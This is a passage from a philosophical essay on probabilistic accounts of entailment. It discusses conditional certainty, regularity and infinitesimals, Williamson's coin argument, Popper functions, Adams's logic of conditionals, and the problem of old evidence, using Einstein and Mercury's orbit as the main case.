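"A and not-B" is true only if every toss lands heads. For every n, an endless run of heads starts with n heads in a row, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. Credence in a claim is never higher than credence in its consequences, so Zoe's credence in the endless run is at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and so on. The only real number within all these bounds is 0. Her credence in "A and not-B" is therefore also 0, so P(B|A) = 1.

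But A does not entail B, because the coin could land heads every time. Giving this outlandish sequence credence 0 does not mean that Zoe has ruled it out. The same calculation gives every other sequence probability 0, however jumbled it looks, because its first n results have a joint probability of 1/2ⁿ. If Zoe had ruled out every sequence to which she gives credence 0, she would have ruled out all of them, even though one of them will occur.

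So in infinite cases, an agent can be certain that a world is not actual without ruling it out. Because the endless run is still epistemically possible for Zoe, A does not subjectively entail B for her, even though she is conditionally certain of B given A. She is also certain that the coin will land tails at some point, but this is not epistemically necessary for her.

### Rewriting logic as probability

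If we consider only finite cases, it can seem natural to translate logic into probability by replacing "A" with "P(A) = 1" and "if A then B" with "P(B|A) = 1". Modus ponens, which derives B from A and "if A then B", then becomes the rule that derives P(B) = 1 from P(A) = 1 and P(B|A) = 1. This rule is sound for credences. If P(A) = 1, then P(B|A) equals P(A and B), so P(A and B) = 1, and P(B) cannot be lower than that.

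The translation is harmless as a way of respelling logical symbols, but it causes problems when we read the new formulas as facts about somebody's credences. In classical logic, at least one of "if the first toss lands heads, so does the second" and "if the first toss lands heads, the second lands tails" must be true, because the conditional is material and the second toss must land heads or tails. Given heads on the first toss, Zoe's credence in each outcome of the second is 1/2, so neither translation is true of her. The translation also changes the subject from coins to Zoe's state of mind.

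The translation does much better as an account of entailment. When there are finitely many worlds and each has positive weight, conditional certainty and entailment match for any A that is true in at least one world. If A is impossible, the ratio is 0/0. Since an impossible claim entails everything, Ernest Adams, who founded the probabilistic logic of conditionals, set P(B|A) to 1 by default whenever P(A) = 0. *Probability Logic* (2019) objects that P(not-B|A) is then also 1, although the two probabilities should sum to 1.

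The default rule is tolerable for a contradiction, because a contradiction entails both B and not-B. It is much worse for the coin, because it would make Zoe certain, on the supposition that every toss lands heads, that the first toss lands tails.

### Giving every possibility some credence

The most direct repair is to require every possibility to have a positive probability, a principle called regularity. Bottazzi and Katz (2025), in *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes*, count Rudolf Carnap, John Kemeny, Abner Shimony and Robert Stalnaker among its early advocates. If Zoe's credences are regular, P(A and not-B) is 0 only when "A and not-B" is impossible, so conditional certainty and entailment match again.

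As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains, regularity is controversial, and real-valued probabilities cannot satisfy it when there are uncountably many possibilities. At most two sequences can have a credence of 1/2 or more, at most three can have 1/3 or more, and so on. Going through these groups in turn would list every sequence with a positive credence. But Georg Cantor proved that no list contains all the infinite sequences of heads and tails, so some sequences must have a credence of zero.

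Defenders of regularity therefore turn to infinitesimals, numbers that are greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number. Abraham Robinson showed in the mid-twentieth century that one can add such numbers to the real numbers and keep the ordinary rules of algebra. Brickhill and Horsten describe one way to use them as probabilities in *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability* (2016). For each finite sample of the possible sequences, one records the share in which a claim is true, then treats the whole pattern of shares as a single number, the claim's probability. A mathematical device called an ultrafilter determines which collections of samples count as "almost all", and one number is smaller than another if its shares are smaller in almost all samples. One can choose the ultrafilter so that each sequence belongs to almost all samples. The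 claim that a particular sequence occurs then has a positive share in almost all samples, so its probability is positive. But almost all samples also contain more than a thousand sequences, so its probability is below 1/1000. The same reasoning applies to every other positive real number, so the probability is infinitesimal.

*Non-Archimedean Probability* (2011) applies this method to the endless coin and gives every sequence the same infinitesimal probability. If we call it ε, then

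P(B|A) = 1 − ε / (1/2) = 1 − 2ε.

This is less than 1, as it should be if A does not entail B. The size of ε depends on the choice of ultrafilter, and Alexander Pruss has objected that infinitesimal probabilities carry more information than any plausible constraint could fix. His objection is fair when infinitesimals are used to measure confidence, but it matters less for entailment, because any positive ε gives the same result, that A does not entail B.

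Regularity makes Zoe's credences a reliable record of what is possible for her, but it also does not explain what makes something possible. To apply it to her, we must already know what is possible for her, since this determines what she must give positive credence to.

### A run that starts one toss later

Williamson (2007), in *How probable is an infinite sequence of heads?*, argued that even infinitesimals cannot save regularity. Let H1 be the claim that every toss lands heads, and H2 the claim that every toss after the first lands heads. For H1 to be true, the first toss must land heads and H2 must be true as well. The tosses are independent, so

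P(H1) = 1/2 × P(H2).

But H2 also describes an endless run of heads with a fair coin. It differs from H1 only in starting a second later, and each toss in one run corresponds to a toss in the other. Williamson concluded that P(H1) = P(H2). Since P(H1) is also half of P(H2), it is half of itself, so it must be 0, even if we allow infinitesimals.

Howson (2016), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, replied that the two events differ in how many sequences of results make them true. Only heads for ever makes H1 true, but two sequences make H2 true, because the first toss can land either way. If each sequence has probability ε, then P(H2) = 2ε, as the equation requires. In *Timothy Williamson's Coin-Flipping Argument* (2019), Howson added that mathematicians had in effect refuted the argument decades before Williamson published it. In 1969 Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg had constructed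 a probability function that gives the same infinitesimal to every point between 0 and 1, each of which we can write in binary as an infinite sequence of heads and tails.

This shows that regularity is consistent, but Williamson's point was that its consequences are hard to believe. Parker, in *Symmetry Arguments Against Regular Probability*, objects that Howson is talking about set-theoretic representations of the events, whereas Williamson was talking about the physical tosses. Williamson's second version of the argument makes this clearer. In it, another fair coin is first tossed at the same moment as the original coin's second toss, and from then on the two coins are tossed side by side for ever. H* is the claim that the new coin always lands heads. Williamson said that H* is as probable as H1, because it makes no difference when the tossing starts, and as probable as H2, because those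 two runs take place in parallel.

A defender of regularity has to reject one of these claims. Howson accepts the first and rejects the second, so two fair coins tossed side by side have different probabilities of landing heads on every toss from that moment on. In the theory in *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), H* and H2 are equally probable, but starting one toss later doubles the probability of an endless run of heads.

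| View | First coin, all tosses (H1) | First coin, from its second toss (H2) | Second coin, all tosses (H*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williamson | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Howson | ε | 2ε | ε |
| *Evaluating the Infinite* | ε | 2ε | 2ε |

The last view is tidier. It also implies that the probability of heads on every odd-numbered toss is the square root of the probability of heads on every toss, which is the same result as tossing the coin half as often. However, it needs a starting point and a unit for time. The suggested starting point is the Big Bang, and the suggested unit is the Planck time, a tiny interval from fundamental physics. It is hard to see why someone's confidence in a run of heads should depend on how long after the Big Bang the run begins.

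Bottazzi and Katz think the trouble comes from numbering the tosses 1, 2, 3 and so on. Robinson's mathematics includes "hyperfinite" collections, which are infinite but behave in many ways like finite ones. If the tosses form such a collection, leaving out the first toss makes it strictly smaller, so there is no reason to expect H1 and H2 to be equally probable. But Bottazzi and Katz note that a hyperfinite collection cannot be what Williamson meant by infinitely many tosses at one-second intervals. Their substitute example may be a better model of a very long series of tosses, but it does not answer his question about an endless one.

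The conflict with symmetry also arises without coins. Howson discusses an example from Barrett in which a fair spinner can stop at any point on a circle. From some starting point, we mark the points reached by taking one step round the circle, two steps, three steps, and so on. Each step is the same irrational fraction of the circumference, so we never land on the same point twice. Rotating the whole set of marks one step further gives the same set without its first mark. A regular probability function must give the rotated set a lower probability, since the spinner could stop at the missing mark. Yet a fair spinner seems to be one for which rotating a set does not change its probability. Counting outcomes helped with H1 and H2, but it does not help here, because both sets are infinite and their marks can be paired one to one.

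Howson accepts the loss of symmetry because it is always infinitesimal, so no observation could reveal it. Jacob Nebel and a co-author go further in a paper forthcoming in *Mind*. They argue that Williamson's argument relies on other assumptions about probability that already conflict with symmetry, and that we should therefore reject symmetry.

But we don't need to decide who is right about fair coins to give an account of entailment. Suppose Zoe finds Williamson's symmetries compelling and gives H1, H2 and H* each credence 0. She is coherent, and she hasn't ruled out an endless run of heads. For her, some claims still follow from others and some don't, so an account of entailment that works only for regular agents doesn't cover her.

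### Conditional credence without the ratio

Zoe can also reason from suppositions to which she gives credence 0. If she supposes that every toss after the first lands heads and asks how likely it is that the first does too, the obvious answer is 1/2, but P(H1)/P(H2) is 0/0. The same problem arises when an agent is certain that she will not do something and asks what would happen if she did.

Some philosophers conclude that the ratio was never the right definition. They take conditional credence as basic and lay down axioms for it directly. *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* traces the formal idea to Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s, with a forerunner in John Maynard Keynes. A Popper function assigns a number from 0 to 1 to every pair of claims, and Brickhill and Horsten give four axioms for it:

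- P(A|A) = 1.
- Unless P(not-A|A) = 1, the credences given A form a probability function.
- P(A and B|D) = P(A|D) × P(B|A and D).
- If P(A|B) = P(B|A) = 1, then every claim has the same probability given A as it has given B.

An agent's ordinary credence in a claim is her credence in it given a logical truth. The second axiom makes an exception for any supposition whose negation is certain given that supposition. One can show that every claim has probability 1 given such a supposition, so the supposition behaves like a contradiction. It is therefore natural to call A impossible for the agent when P(not-A|A) = 1, and necessary for her when P(A|not-A) = 1.

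This test gives the right result for the coin. Zoe is certain that some toss will land tails. But if she supposes that none will, her credence that some toss lands tails is 0, so the claim is not necessary for her. "The first toss lands heads or it doesn't" passes the test, because its negation is a contradiction.

Popper functions also show that conditional certainty lacks some basic features of entailment. If A entails B, then not-B entails not-A. In the coin case P(B|A) = 1, and not-B is H2, the claim that every toss after the first lands heads. Given H2, the first toss is still as likely to land heads as tails, so P(not-A|not-B) is only 1/2. Adams's default value of 1 would have hidden this failure.

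Gilio, Over and colleagues (2023), in *On Trivalent Logics, Compound Conditionals, and Probabilistic Deduction Theorems*, say that the agent has to judge probabilities under such suppositions directly, by supposing the condition, changing as little else as she can, and seeing how confident she is. This is easy enough for H2 but not always. In a puzzle by David Builes, discussed in *Chance and the Continuum Hypothesis* (2021), we suppose that only finitely many tosses land heads, and ask how likely the first toss is to land heads. Builes thinks the answer is less than 1/2. But whether the number of heads is finite depends only on the other tosses, so if the first toss is independent of them, the answer should be exactly 1/2.

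Popper functions don't fully escape Williamson's argument either. All three of his runs can now have an unconditional probability of 0, but Zoe can suppose that at least one of them occurs and compare them on that supposition. H1 is then half as probable as H2, and by the two symmetries H* is as probable as each of them, which is impossible. This is less surprising given Brickhill and Horsten's theorem that every Popper function differs by at most an infinitesimal from some regular infinitesimal-valued probability function, and vice versa. Still, a Popper function doesn't force Zoe to say that one run is more probable than another before she supposes anything, which makes the asymmetry easier to accept.

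### Certainty on every further supposition

We can use Popper functions to define a stricter relation than conditional certainty. An agent has *robust conditional certainty* of B given A if P(B|A and C) = 1 for every further supposition C, including those with probability 0. In the coin case, let C be H2. Then A and C together mean that every toss lands heads, and on that supposition Zoe's credence in B is 0, so her certainty of B given A is not robust. But she is robustly certain that the first toss lands heads given that every toss does, because no further supposition allows every toss to land heads without the first landing heads.

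There is a shorter test. If the agent is robustly certain of B given A, she must remain certain of B when C is not-B. But given "A and not-B" she is also certain of not-B, and no probability function assigns 1 to both. By the second axiom, "A and not-B" must be impossible for her in Popper's sense. The converse also holds. Suppose that "A and not-B" is impossible for her, and take any C that is compatible with A. The third axiom gives

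P(not-B and B|A and C) = P(not-B|A and C) × P(B|A and C and not-B).

The left-hand side is the probability of a contradiction, so it is 0. The last factor is 1, because adding C to an impossible supposition leaves it impossible. So P(not-B|A and C) must be 0, and she remains certain of B. If C is incompatible with A, everything, including B, has probability 1 given both.

Robust conditional certainty is thus very close to entailment, but it is stricter than *subjective* entailment. For Zoe, "there is a hen" subjectively entailed "there is no dog" because of what she believed about the owner. But she can still suppose that the owner has been careless and that both animals are in the yard. On that supposition she is certain that there is a dog, so her earlier certainty was not robust. Robust conditional certainty therefore distinguishes a connection that she cannot coherently suppose to fail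 from one that she accepts because of what she has heard about the owner. Ordinary conditional certainty does not, and it also holds between any supposition with positive credence and any fact that she is already certain of, such as an old observation of Mercury's orbit.

However, this relation brings back logical omniscience. The second axiom requires credences on any possible supposition to obey the probability axioms, so a logical falsehood cannot be a possible supposition. An agent might count the axioms of arithmetic as part of logic and wonder about a digit of π that is in fact a 7. If her conditional credences form a Popper function, then on the supposition that the digit is a 3, she is certain both that a bet on 3 wins and that it loses. A real person can suppose that the digit is a 3 and sensibly conclude that a bet on 3 wins and bets on other digits lose.

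### What holds for every probability function

A single agent's credences may not show whether A logically entails B, even though the credences of all possible agents would. If A does not entail B, then A is true and B is false in some world, and an agent could put all her credence in that world, so that P(A) = 1 and P(B) = 0. So A entails B exactly when *every* probability function that gives A a positive probability has P(B|A) = 1. In the coin case, someone can coherently be certain that the coin has two heads, and her credence in B given A is then 0. Zoe's was 1 because she thought the coin was fair.

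Premises with probability 0 need not be an exception. Gilio, Pfeifer and Sanfilippo, in *Probabilistic entailment and iterated conditionals*, follow de Finetti in treating P(B|A) as the price of a conditional bet. The bet pays 1 if A and B are both true and nothing if A is true and B is false, and the buyer gets her money back if A is false. If A is possible and entails B, the bet pays 1 whenever A is true, so anyone who sells it for less than 1 loses money in every such case. The only coherent price is therefore 1, even for someone whose credence in A is 0.

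Considering all probability functions recovers logical entailment, but the result no longer depends on the agent. It depends on her again if we consider only the functions that put all their weight on worlds she has left open. If P(B|A) = 1 for every one of these that gives A a positive probability, then no open world makes A true and B false, which is the definition of subjective entailment. Zoe's open worlds include the endless run of heads, and because of the function with all its weight there, A does not subjectively entail B for her. In the case of the hen and the dog there is no such function, because she has ruled out the world it would need. The definition works for infinitely many worlds and does not require regularity. But it doesn't explain how a world comes to be open, so we still can't tell from Zoe's credences alone what follows from what for her.

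### Premises that are less than certain

People rarely reason from premises they are certain of. Adams therefore defined validity in terms of uncertainty, where the uncertainty of a claim is 1 minus its probability. An inference is probabilistically valid if, for every probability function, the uncertainty of the conclusion is no greater than the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. For claims built with "and", "or" and "not", exactly the same inferences are valid as in classical logic.

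The differences appear with conditionals. Adams held that how far one can assert "if A then C" goes with P(C|A), and he used this number when calculating uncertainties. Modus ponens is still valid. But contraposition, which leads from "if A then C" to "if not-C then not-A", fails, as we can see from an example in *Dynamic Probabilistic Entailment* (2022), by van Rooij and Mirabile. Lucy has applied for a job at a bank, and her mother thinks that if Lucy does well in the interview, she will be hired. Suppose her mother's credences are these:

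| | Hired | Not hired |
|---|---|---|
| Does well | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Does badly | 0 | 0.01 |

Her credence that Lucy is hired, given that she does well, is 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. Her credence that Lucy did badly, given that she is not hired, is 0.01/0.10, or only 0.1. So a premise with an uncertainty of about 0.09 has led to a conclusion with an uncertainty of 0.9.

Adding a condition to the "if" part of a conditional is also invalid. If Tweety is a bird, he can very probably fly, but if he is a penguin, and so a bird, he almost certainly can't. Adams's convenient test for such cases ranks possible worlds so that each is far more probable than the ones below it. "If A then C" passes when the highest world with A and C is above the highest with A and not-C. "If Tweety is a bird, he can fly" therefore passes, but "if Tweety is a penguin, he can fly" fails because he can't fly in the highest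 world where he is a penguin.

When the suppositions have positive probability, these failures occur only if the conditional credence is below 1. If Lucy's mother were certain that Lucy would be hired if she did well, she would give no credence to Lucy doing well and not being hired, so she could safely contrapose. But in the endless coin case, contraposition fails even with conditional certainty.

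Van Rooij and Mirabile think that Adams's test still counts too many inferences as valid, including modus tollens, the inference from "if A then C" and "not-C" to "not-A". Suppose Lucy's mother accepts that if Lucy did well, she was hired, and then learns that Lucy was not hired. Her credence that Lucy did badly may still be only 0.1. In their experiment with 159 participants, most people rejected such conclusions, both when they were stated as conditionals and when the second premise was presented as news. Van Rooij and Mirabile propose a "dynamic" kind of entailment under which modus tollens is invalid.

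A reviewer of their paper suggested that the inference is valid and that the news has undermined its first premise. The numbers support this, since the mother's credence that Lucy is hired, given that she did well, falls from 0.91 to 0 once she knows that Lucy was not hired. There is no time at which she has little doubt about both premises and a lot of doubt about the conclusion. Adams's test applies to credences held at the same time, and it would be a mistake to use it as a rule for changing them.

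More recent work defines probabilistic entailment, or p-entailment, in terms of certainty. In Gilio, Pfeifer and Sanfilippo's definition, premises p-entail a conclusion if it is coherent to give all the premises probability 1, and every coherent assignment that does so also gives the conclusion probability 1. Here A does not p-entail B, since the believer in a two-headed coin is certain of A but gives B probability 0.

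Gilio and colleagues also found a sense in which the original proposal was right. They treat "B given A" as a quantity equal to the payout of the conditional bet: 1 if A and B are both true, 0 if A is true and B is false, and P(B|A) if A is false. A possible claim A p-entails B exactly when this quantity is 1 *whatever happens*. For Zoe it is 1 on every sequence of tosses except the endless run of heads, where it is 0. Her conditional certainty means that its expected value is 1, but entailment would require the endless run of heads to be impossible.

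The gap between the two also affects the deduction theorem, a basic result in logic. It says that B follows from some premises together with A exactly when the material conditional "A ⊃ B" follows from those premises alone. Gilio, Over and colleagues (2024) show in *On trivalent logics, probabilistic weak deduction theorems, and a general import-export principle* that this fails for p-entailment if we replace the material conditional with "B given A", though they prove weaker versions for restricted cases. The coin provides a counterexample. From "some toss lands tails, or it will rain in Lima tomorrow" and "no toss lands tails", it follows that it will rain in Lima tomorrow. Zoe is certain of the first premise because she is certain that some toss will land tails. Yet if she supposes that none does, she has no more reason than before to expect rain.

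## Mercury's orbit, and learning that a theory entails a known fact

Mercury travels round the Sun in an ellipse that slowly turns. The pull of the other planets accounts for most of this turning, but in 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Newton's theory left a small part of it unexplained. Later measurements put the unexplained part at about 43 seconds of arc a century, or roughly a hundredth of a degree. Astronomers searched for an unseen planet that might be causing it but never found one. In November 1915 Albert Einstein calculated that general relativity, his new theory of gravity, yields the unexplained amount. As Howson recalls in *Putting on the Garber Style?* (2017), Einstein hadn't used Mercury's orbit to construct the theory, and Einstein wrote that the discovery gave him heart palpitations.

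In his book *Theory and Evidence* (1980), Clark Glymour argued that the standard theory of credence can't explain why this discovery should have made Einstein more confident. Let T be general relativity and E the excess turning of Mercury's orbit. By 1915 E was old news, so suppose that Einstein's credence in it was 1. His credence in not-E was then 0, and so was his credence in "T and not-E", which makes P(T and E) equal to P(T). Therefore

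P(T|E) = P(T and E) / P(E) = P(T) / 1 = P(T).

Conditionalizing on E leaves his credence in T unchanged. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. Glymour's other examples were Copernicus, who relied on observations going back thousands of years, and Newton, who argued for universal gravitation from Kepler's already published laws of planetary motion.

Measurement uncertainty does little to solve the problem. Jeffrey's *Bayesianism with a Human Face* (1983) proves that conditionalizing on E can't change an agent's credence in T by more than her prior doubt about E. If she was already 99.9% sure of Mercury's excess precession, her credence in T can move by at most 0.001.

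### Certain given anything

If Einstein gave T positive credence, the same reasoning shows that P(E|T) was already 1 before he did any calculation. This was also true of every other theory he took seriously, because whatever an agent is certain of is certain for her given anything that has positive credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology* points out that E is equally certain given not-T, so E can't favour either.

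The example of the endless run of heads used infinitely many possibilities to separate conditional certainty from entailment, but here a handful is enough. In October 1915, Mercury's orbit had the excess in every world Einstein had left open. He was therefore certain of E given T and of the material conditional T ⊃ E, and T even subjectively entailed E for him. Yet he still had to work out whether T entailed E. Since he already had the other three, none of them can be what he learned in November.

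One could reply to Glymour that E *would* have raised Einstein's credence in T if he hadn't already known it. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), accepts some version of this as an account of why Mercury's orbit is still good evidence for relativity, even though it no longer makes anyone more confident. It is hard, though, to specify what everyone's credences would have been without E. The reply also doesn't explain why Einstein's confidence actually rose in 1915, when he already knew E.

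Garber therefore looks at when such rises occur. If a scientist builds a theory to yield a known fact, and knows from the start that it does, the fact gives her no further reason for confidence, because her initial credence already reflects the fit. Her confidence rises when she learns only later that the theory yields the fact, which is a logical or mathematical discovery. A logically omniscient agent would have seen the connection at once, and Glymour's conclusion is correct for her. Garber agrees with Hacking that ignorance of logic need not be more irrational than ignorance of ordinary facts.

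### A credence in the entailment itself

I. J. Good had suggested a simple model of logical learning in which an agent who discovers that T entails E sets P(E|T) to 1 and adjusts her other credences until they are coherent. Garber objects that many different adjustments would satisfy this rule. If an agent begins with a credence of 0.2 in T and 0.1 in "T and E", she can lower the credence in T to 0.1, raise the credence in "T and E" to 0.2, or raise both to 0.3. In Einstein's case, Good's rule has no effect, because P(E|T) is already 1. Pettigrew's method of ruling out worlds also has no effect if the agent has no credence in the entailment itself, because the worlds where T is true and E is false are already ruled out.

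Garber's alternative is for the agent to conditionalize on the claim that T entails E. She can do this only if her credence in that claim was below 1, which coherence seems to forbid. Garber avoids this problem by requiring coherence only over a local language. He thinks that probability theory is like a pocket calculator, into which a scientist enters only the sentences that matter to the problem at hand. Some philosophers instead imagine a scientific robot with a credence in every sentence of a single language that can state every hypothesis and all possible evidence. Garber's local language contains only the basic sentences the scientist enters and whatever she can build from them with "and", "or" and "not". The calculator treats each basic sentence as a unit with no internal structure.

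He then adds a new basic sentence, X, which the scientist reads as "T entails E". The possible worlds for this problem are the ways of making the basic sentences true or false. X is true in some of them and false in others, so coherence alone permits any credence in it. To make X behave like an entailment, Garber adds a probabilistic version of modus ponens:

P(E|T and X) = 1, whenever P(T and X) is positive.

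An equivalent form that also covers the case where P(T and X) = 0 is P(T and E and X) = P(T and X). Anyone who becomes certain of X is therefore also certain of T ⊃ E. She also gives zero credence to T being true and entailing two contradictory claims.

Garber proved that the new condition doesn't bring back logical omniscience. There is a probability function that satisfies the condition for all pairs of claims A and B built from the original basic sentences, and that gives "A entails B" a credence strictly between 0 and 1 in all cases but one. When A is a tautology and B a contradiction, the credence must be 0. But this function gives credence 1 only to tautologies, and the claim about Mercury's orbit isn't one, so Garber proved a further theorem for old evidence. When T and E are separate basic sentences, an agent can be certain of E, have any credences strictly between 0 and 1 in T and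 in X, and be more confident of T given X than of T alone.

Suppose that Einstein's credences before the calculation were these, with E true throughout:

| | T entails E | T does not entail E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| T is true | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| T is false | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1 |

After doing the calculation, he conditionalizes on X, and his credence in T rises from 0.20 to 0.15/0.40 = 0.375. If he had found that T does not entail E, his credence would have fallen to 0.05/0.60, or about 0.08.

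Learning X raises the probability of T exactly when X is more likely if T is true than if T is false. Here the two figures are 0.15/0.20 = 0.75 and 0.25/0.80, or about 0.31. With 0.08 in the top left cell and the same totals, both would be 0.4, and the calculation would leave the probability of T unchanged. With a number below 0.08, the calculation would count against T. So the theorem shows that a rise is possible, but not that Einstein ought to have had the credences that produce one. Garber says he couldn't find an illuminating description of the circumstances in which we should expect a rise. He leaves the historical question to others, although he mentions that Glymour thought the facts about Einstein fitted his analysis.

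### What the new sentence means

Garber's condition is necessary for X to mean "T entails E", but far from sufficient. Garber himself notes that "T and E" would also satisfy it. If X meant "T and E", Einstein would have become certain of relativity on learning X.

The trouble is worse when E is already certain, since *every* sentence then satisfies the condition. Let X be "it will rain in Lima tomorrow". Einstein's credence in the conjunction of T, E and X is the same as his credence in the conjunction of T and X, because adding a certainty to a claim doesn't change its probability. The table would look the same if we changed the headings to rain and no rain. The condition also fails to distinguish entailment from conditional certainty. Jeffrey observes that it would still hold if we read X as "P(E|T) = 1". On that reading, Einstein would have nothing to discover, provided that he knows his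 own credences.

A stricter condition would require robust conditional certainty of E given T and X. Rain in Lima would fail this condition, because Einstein can suppose that it rains, that relativity is true and that Mercury's orbit has no excess. But "T and E" would still pass.

The condition also constrains Einstein's credences involving other sentences. Suppose the language also contains the sentence "T entails that the excess is 10 seconds a century". Einstein is certain that the excess is not 10 seconds, so the condition requires him to give no credence to T being true and having this consequence. A sentence about rain couldn't take the place of this one unless he thought that it and relativity couldn't both be true. We could also require that if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C. Garber lists several such principles that don't follow from his condition. He is willing to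 add them, but he warns that each addition leaves the agent less freedom and brings her closer to omniscience.

Most of the meaning of X therefore comes from what the scientist takes the sentence to say and what she would accept as a proof of it, rather than from the calculator. Garber replies that the same is true of T and E, which seems fair, since no assignment of probabilities fixes what its basic sentences are about. But this dependence on outside meaning limits what his construction can contribute to a definition of entailment for an agent. The construction can describe how her other credences should respond when she comes to believe that one claim entails another, but it doesn't reduce that belief to facts about her credences in the two claims.

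For the same reason, Garber rejects the rule that anyone certain of T ⊃ E must also be certain of X. Einstein was certain of E, so he was certain of A ⊃ E for every theory A. Under the rule, he would have had to be certain that every theory, including Newton's, entails E.

### Why entailing a known fact should help

Jeffrey thought this account was missing something. The test for whether X raises the probability of T doesn't depend on E being known, or even likely. A theory can also lose credibility when we discover that it has a true consequence. If a theory of acupuncture turned out to imply the correct value of the gravitational red shift, we would naturally suspect that it contradicts itself and therefore implies everything.

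His remedy, which he worked out with David Lewis, John Etchemendy and Calvin Normore, starts from the thought that a theory on some subject ought to get that subject right. Jeffrey's example is Newton, who probably expected his theory to yield the truth about the tides before he knew in detail what the truth was. The reasoning carries over to Mercury. Let S be the claim that T yields some figure for the excess, right or wrong, and let R be the claim that it yields the right one. A true theory can't yield a wrong figure, so P(T and S) = P(T and R). But a false theory can, so as long as Einstein gives that some credence, P(R) is less than P(S). If P(T and R) is positive, then

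P(T|R) = P(T and R) / P(R) > P(T and S) / P(S) = P(T|S).

So if learning that T yields some figure or other would not have lowered Einstein's confidence in T, learning that it yields the right figure must have raised it.

This can explain the numbers in the table. Suppose that Einstein's credence that T yields a figure is 0.75, whether T is true or false. Then P(T and S) is 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15, all of which goes to the right figure. His credence that T is false and yields the right figure is 0.25, and his credence that T is false and yields a wrong one is 0.35, so P(R) is 0.40 and P(T|R) is 0.375. For someone certain that E gives the right figure, learning R is the same as learning X. Einstein's knowledge of E now makes a difference, because it leaves him no credence that relativity is true and yields another number. The acupuncture theory isn't a counterexample, because learning that it yields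 any figure for the red shift would already make us doubt it.

John Earman refined the argument further in 1992, and Howson credits him with deriving the rise in credence that Garber had only shown to be possible. Earman also insisted that Mercury's orbit "did (and does)" strongly support Einstein's theory, but the method explains only why Einstein's confidence rose at the time. After November 1915 Einstein was certain of X as well as E, so conditionalizing on X could no more raise his confidence in T than conditionalizing on E could. To explain what supports relativity today, Garber still needs his account of what would have happened if E had been unknown.

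### The logic the agent must still know

Even with the local language, the agent must still be omniscient about the tautologies and entailments that depend only on "and", "or" and "not". This is easy with only T, E and X, because there are just eight combinations of true and false, but Garber's theorems allow infinitely many basic sentences.

As Skipper and Bjerring report in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Ellery Eells objected in 1985 that even a local language contains logical truths so complex that it would be wrong to require certainty about them. Computer science supports him. Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that a method that quickly recognised every tautology would also give fast solutions to a vast range of other problems, for which nobody has ever found any. Most computer scientists therefore believe that no such method exists. Garber doesn't require agents to know what relativity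 entails, but he still requires them to be certain of every logical truth in the local language, which nobody could fully achieve.

A forum post, *Does Probability Theory Require Deductive or Merely Boolean Omniscience?*, argues that the axioms only ever required this more limited kind of omniscience. A poker player can use probabilities without taking any view on Fermat's Last Theorem. One commenter replied that if the agent's language can't express the theorem, the agent has no credence in it at all, rather than a credence below 1. That is right about poker, but Garber's agent does have a credence in X and can bet on it.

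Eells raised another objection in 1990. Suppose the local language has sentences for "there is a hen" and "there is a dog". Zoe has to be certain of "if there is a hen and a dog, there is a hen", because it is a tautology. But the sentence she reads as "'there is a hen and a dog' entails 'there is a hen'" is one of the basic sentences, so she may doubt it. Howson calls this "selective blindness", since her credences are coherent only if we ignore what the sentences mean. Garber had anticipated the point and answered that Zoe can be certain that a conditional is *true* without being certain that it is *logically* true. If this still seems odd, he would let us add a rule that makes her certain of the entailment whenever the conditional is a tautology of the local language. The rule does little harm to his account, because the entailments scientists care about almost always depend on more than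 "and", "or" and "not".

Skipper and Bjerring object more generally that people fall short of omniscience because they have limited time and brainpower, not because they speak a small language. This is a good reason not to treat the construction as a model of the human mind. It matters less if the aim is to describe how one discovery should change a scientist's opinions, since she can easily do the elementary logic involved.

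### Whether the fact or the entailment is the evidence

Howson thinks that the whole approach misidentifies the evidence. Kurt Gödel showed how to code sentences and proofs as numbers, so "T entails E" becomes the arithmetical statement that some number codes a proof of E from T. On Garber's account, then, a purely arithmetical fact confirmed a theory of gravity, which Howson finds bizarre. But a detective who adds up the times in a railway timetable and finds that a suspect could have reached the house by midnight has good reason to be more suspicious of him. The sum matters because of other things the detective knows, just as Einstein's calculation mattered because he knew about Mercury's orbit.

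Howson's main objection is that Einstein and later physicists all said that Mercury's *motion* confirmed relativity, and a good theory of confirmation should agree with them unless it can show that they were mistaken. He would leave E out of the background information and ask how likely it was with and without relativity. The odds on a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its negation, and the rule for updating them is

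new odds on T = old odds on T × P(E|T) / P(E|not-T).

Suppose that the credence in T starts at 0.20, which is odds of 1 to 4, and that E is certain given T and has a probability of 1/50 otherwise. Conditioning on E raises the odds to 50 to 4 and the credence in T to about 0.93. In this calculation the increase comes from the evidence of Mercury's orbit, and the result is the same today as in 1915.

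An agent who already knows all of logic can do Einstein's calculation of Mercury's orbit as soon as she thinks of general relativity. Howson accepts that discovering the entailment was almost certainly the immediate cause of physicists' increased confidence, but he distinguishes between causing confidence and confirming a theory, since a drug could cause confidence too. Unlike a drug, though, the calculation gave Einstein a reason to be more confident. Howson's account seems better for explaining what supports relativity, and Garber's for explaining why it was reasonable for Einstein to change his mind when he did. Only the second explanation has to describe an agent who doesn't yet know what follows from what.

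Strict entailment is also a poor description of what Einstein found. He treated Mercury as a point moving in a perfectly symmetrical field, used approximations, and compared his 43 seconds with an observed value of 45, give or take 5. In 2015 Jan Sprenger, and separately Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson, revised Garber's method so that the agent learns that T *explains* E, where the explanation may fall short of a proof. Hartmann and Fitelson add two sentences, one for "T adequately explains E" and one for "T's nearest rival adequately explains E". They assume, in effect, that T is at least as credible in each case where it explains E as in each case where it doesn't, and nearly always more so. Averaging over these cases shows that learning that T explains E raises the agent's credence in T. They don't need to assume that E is certain, but their assumptions come close to stating the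 result.

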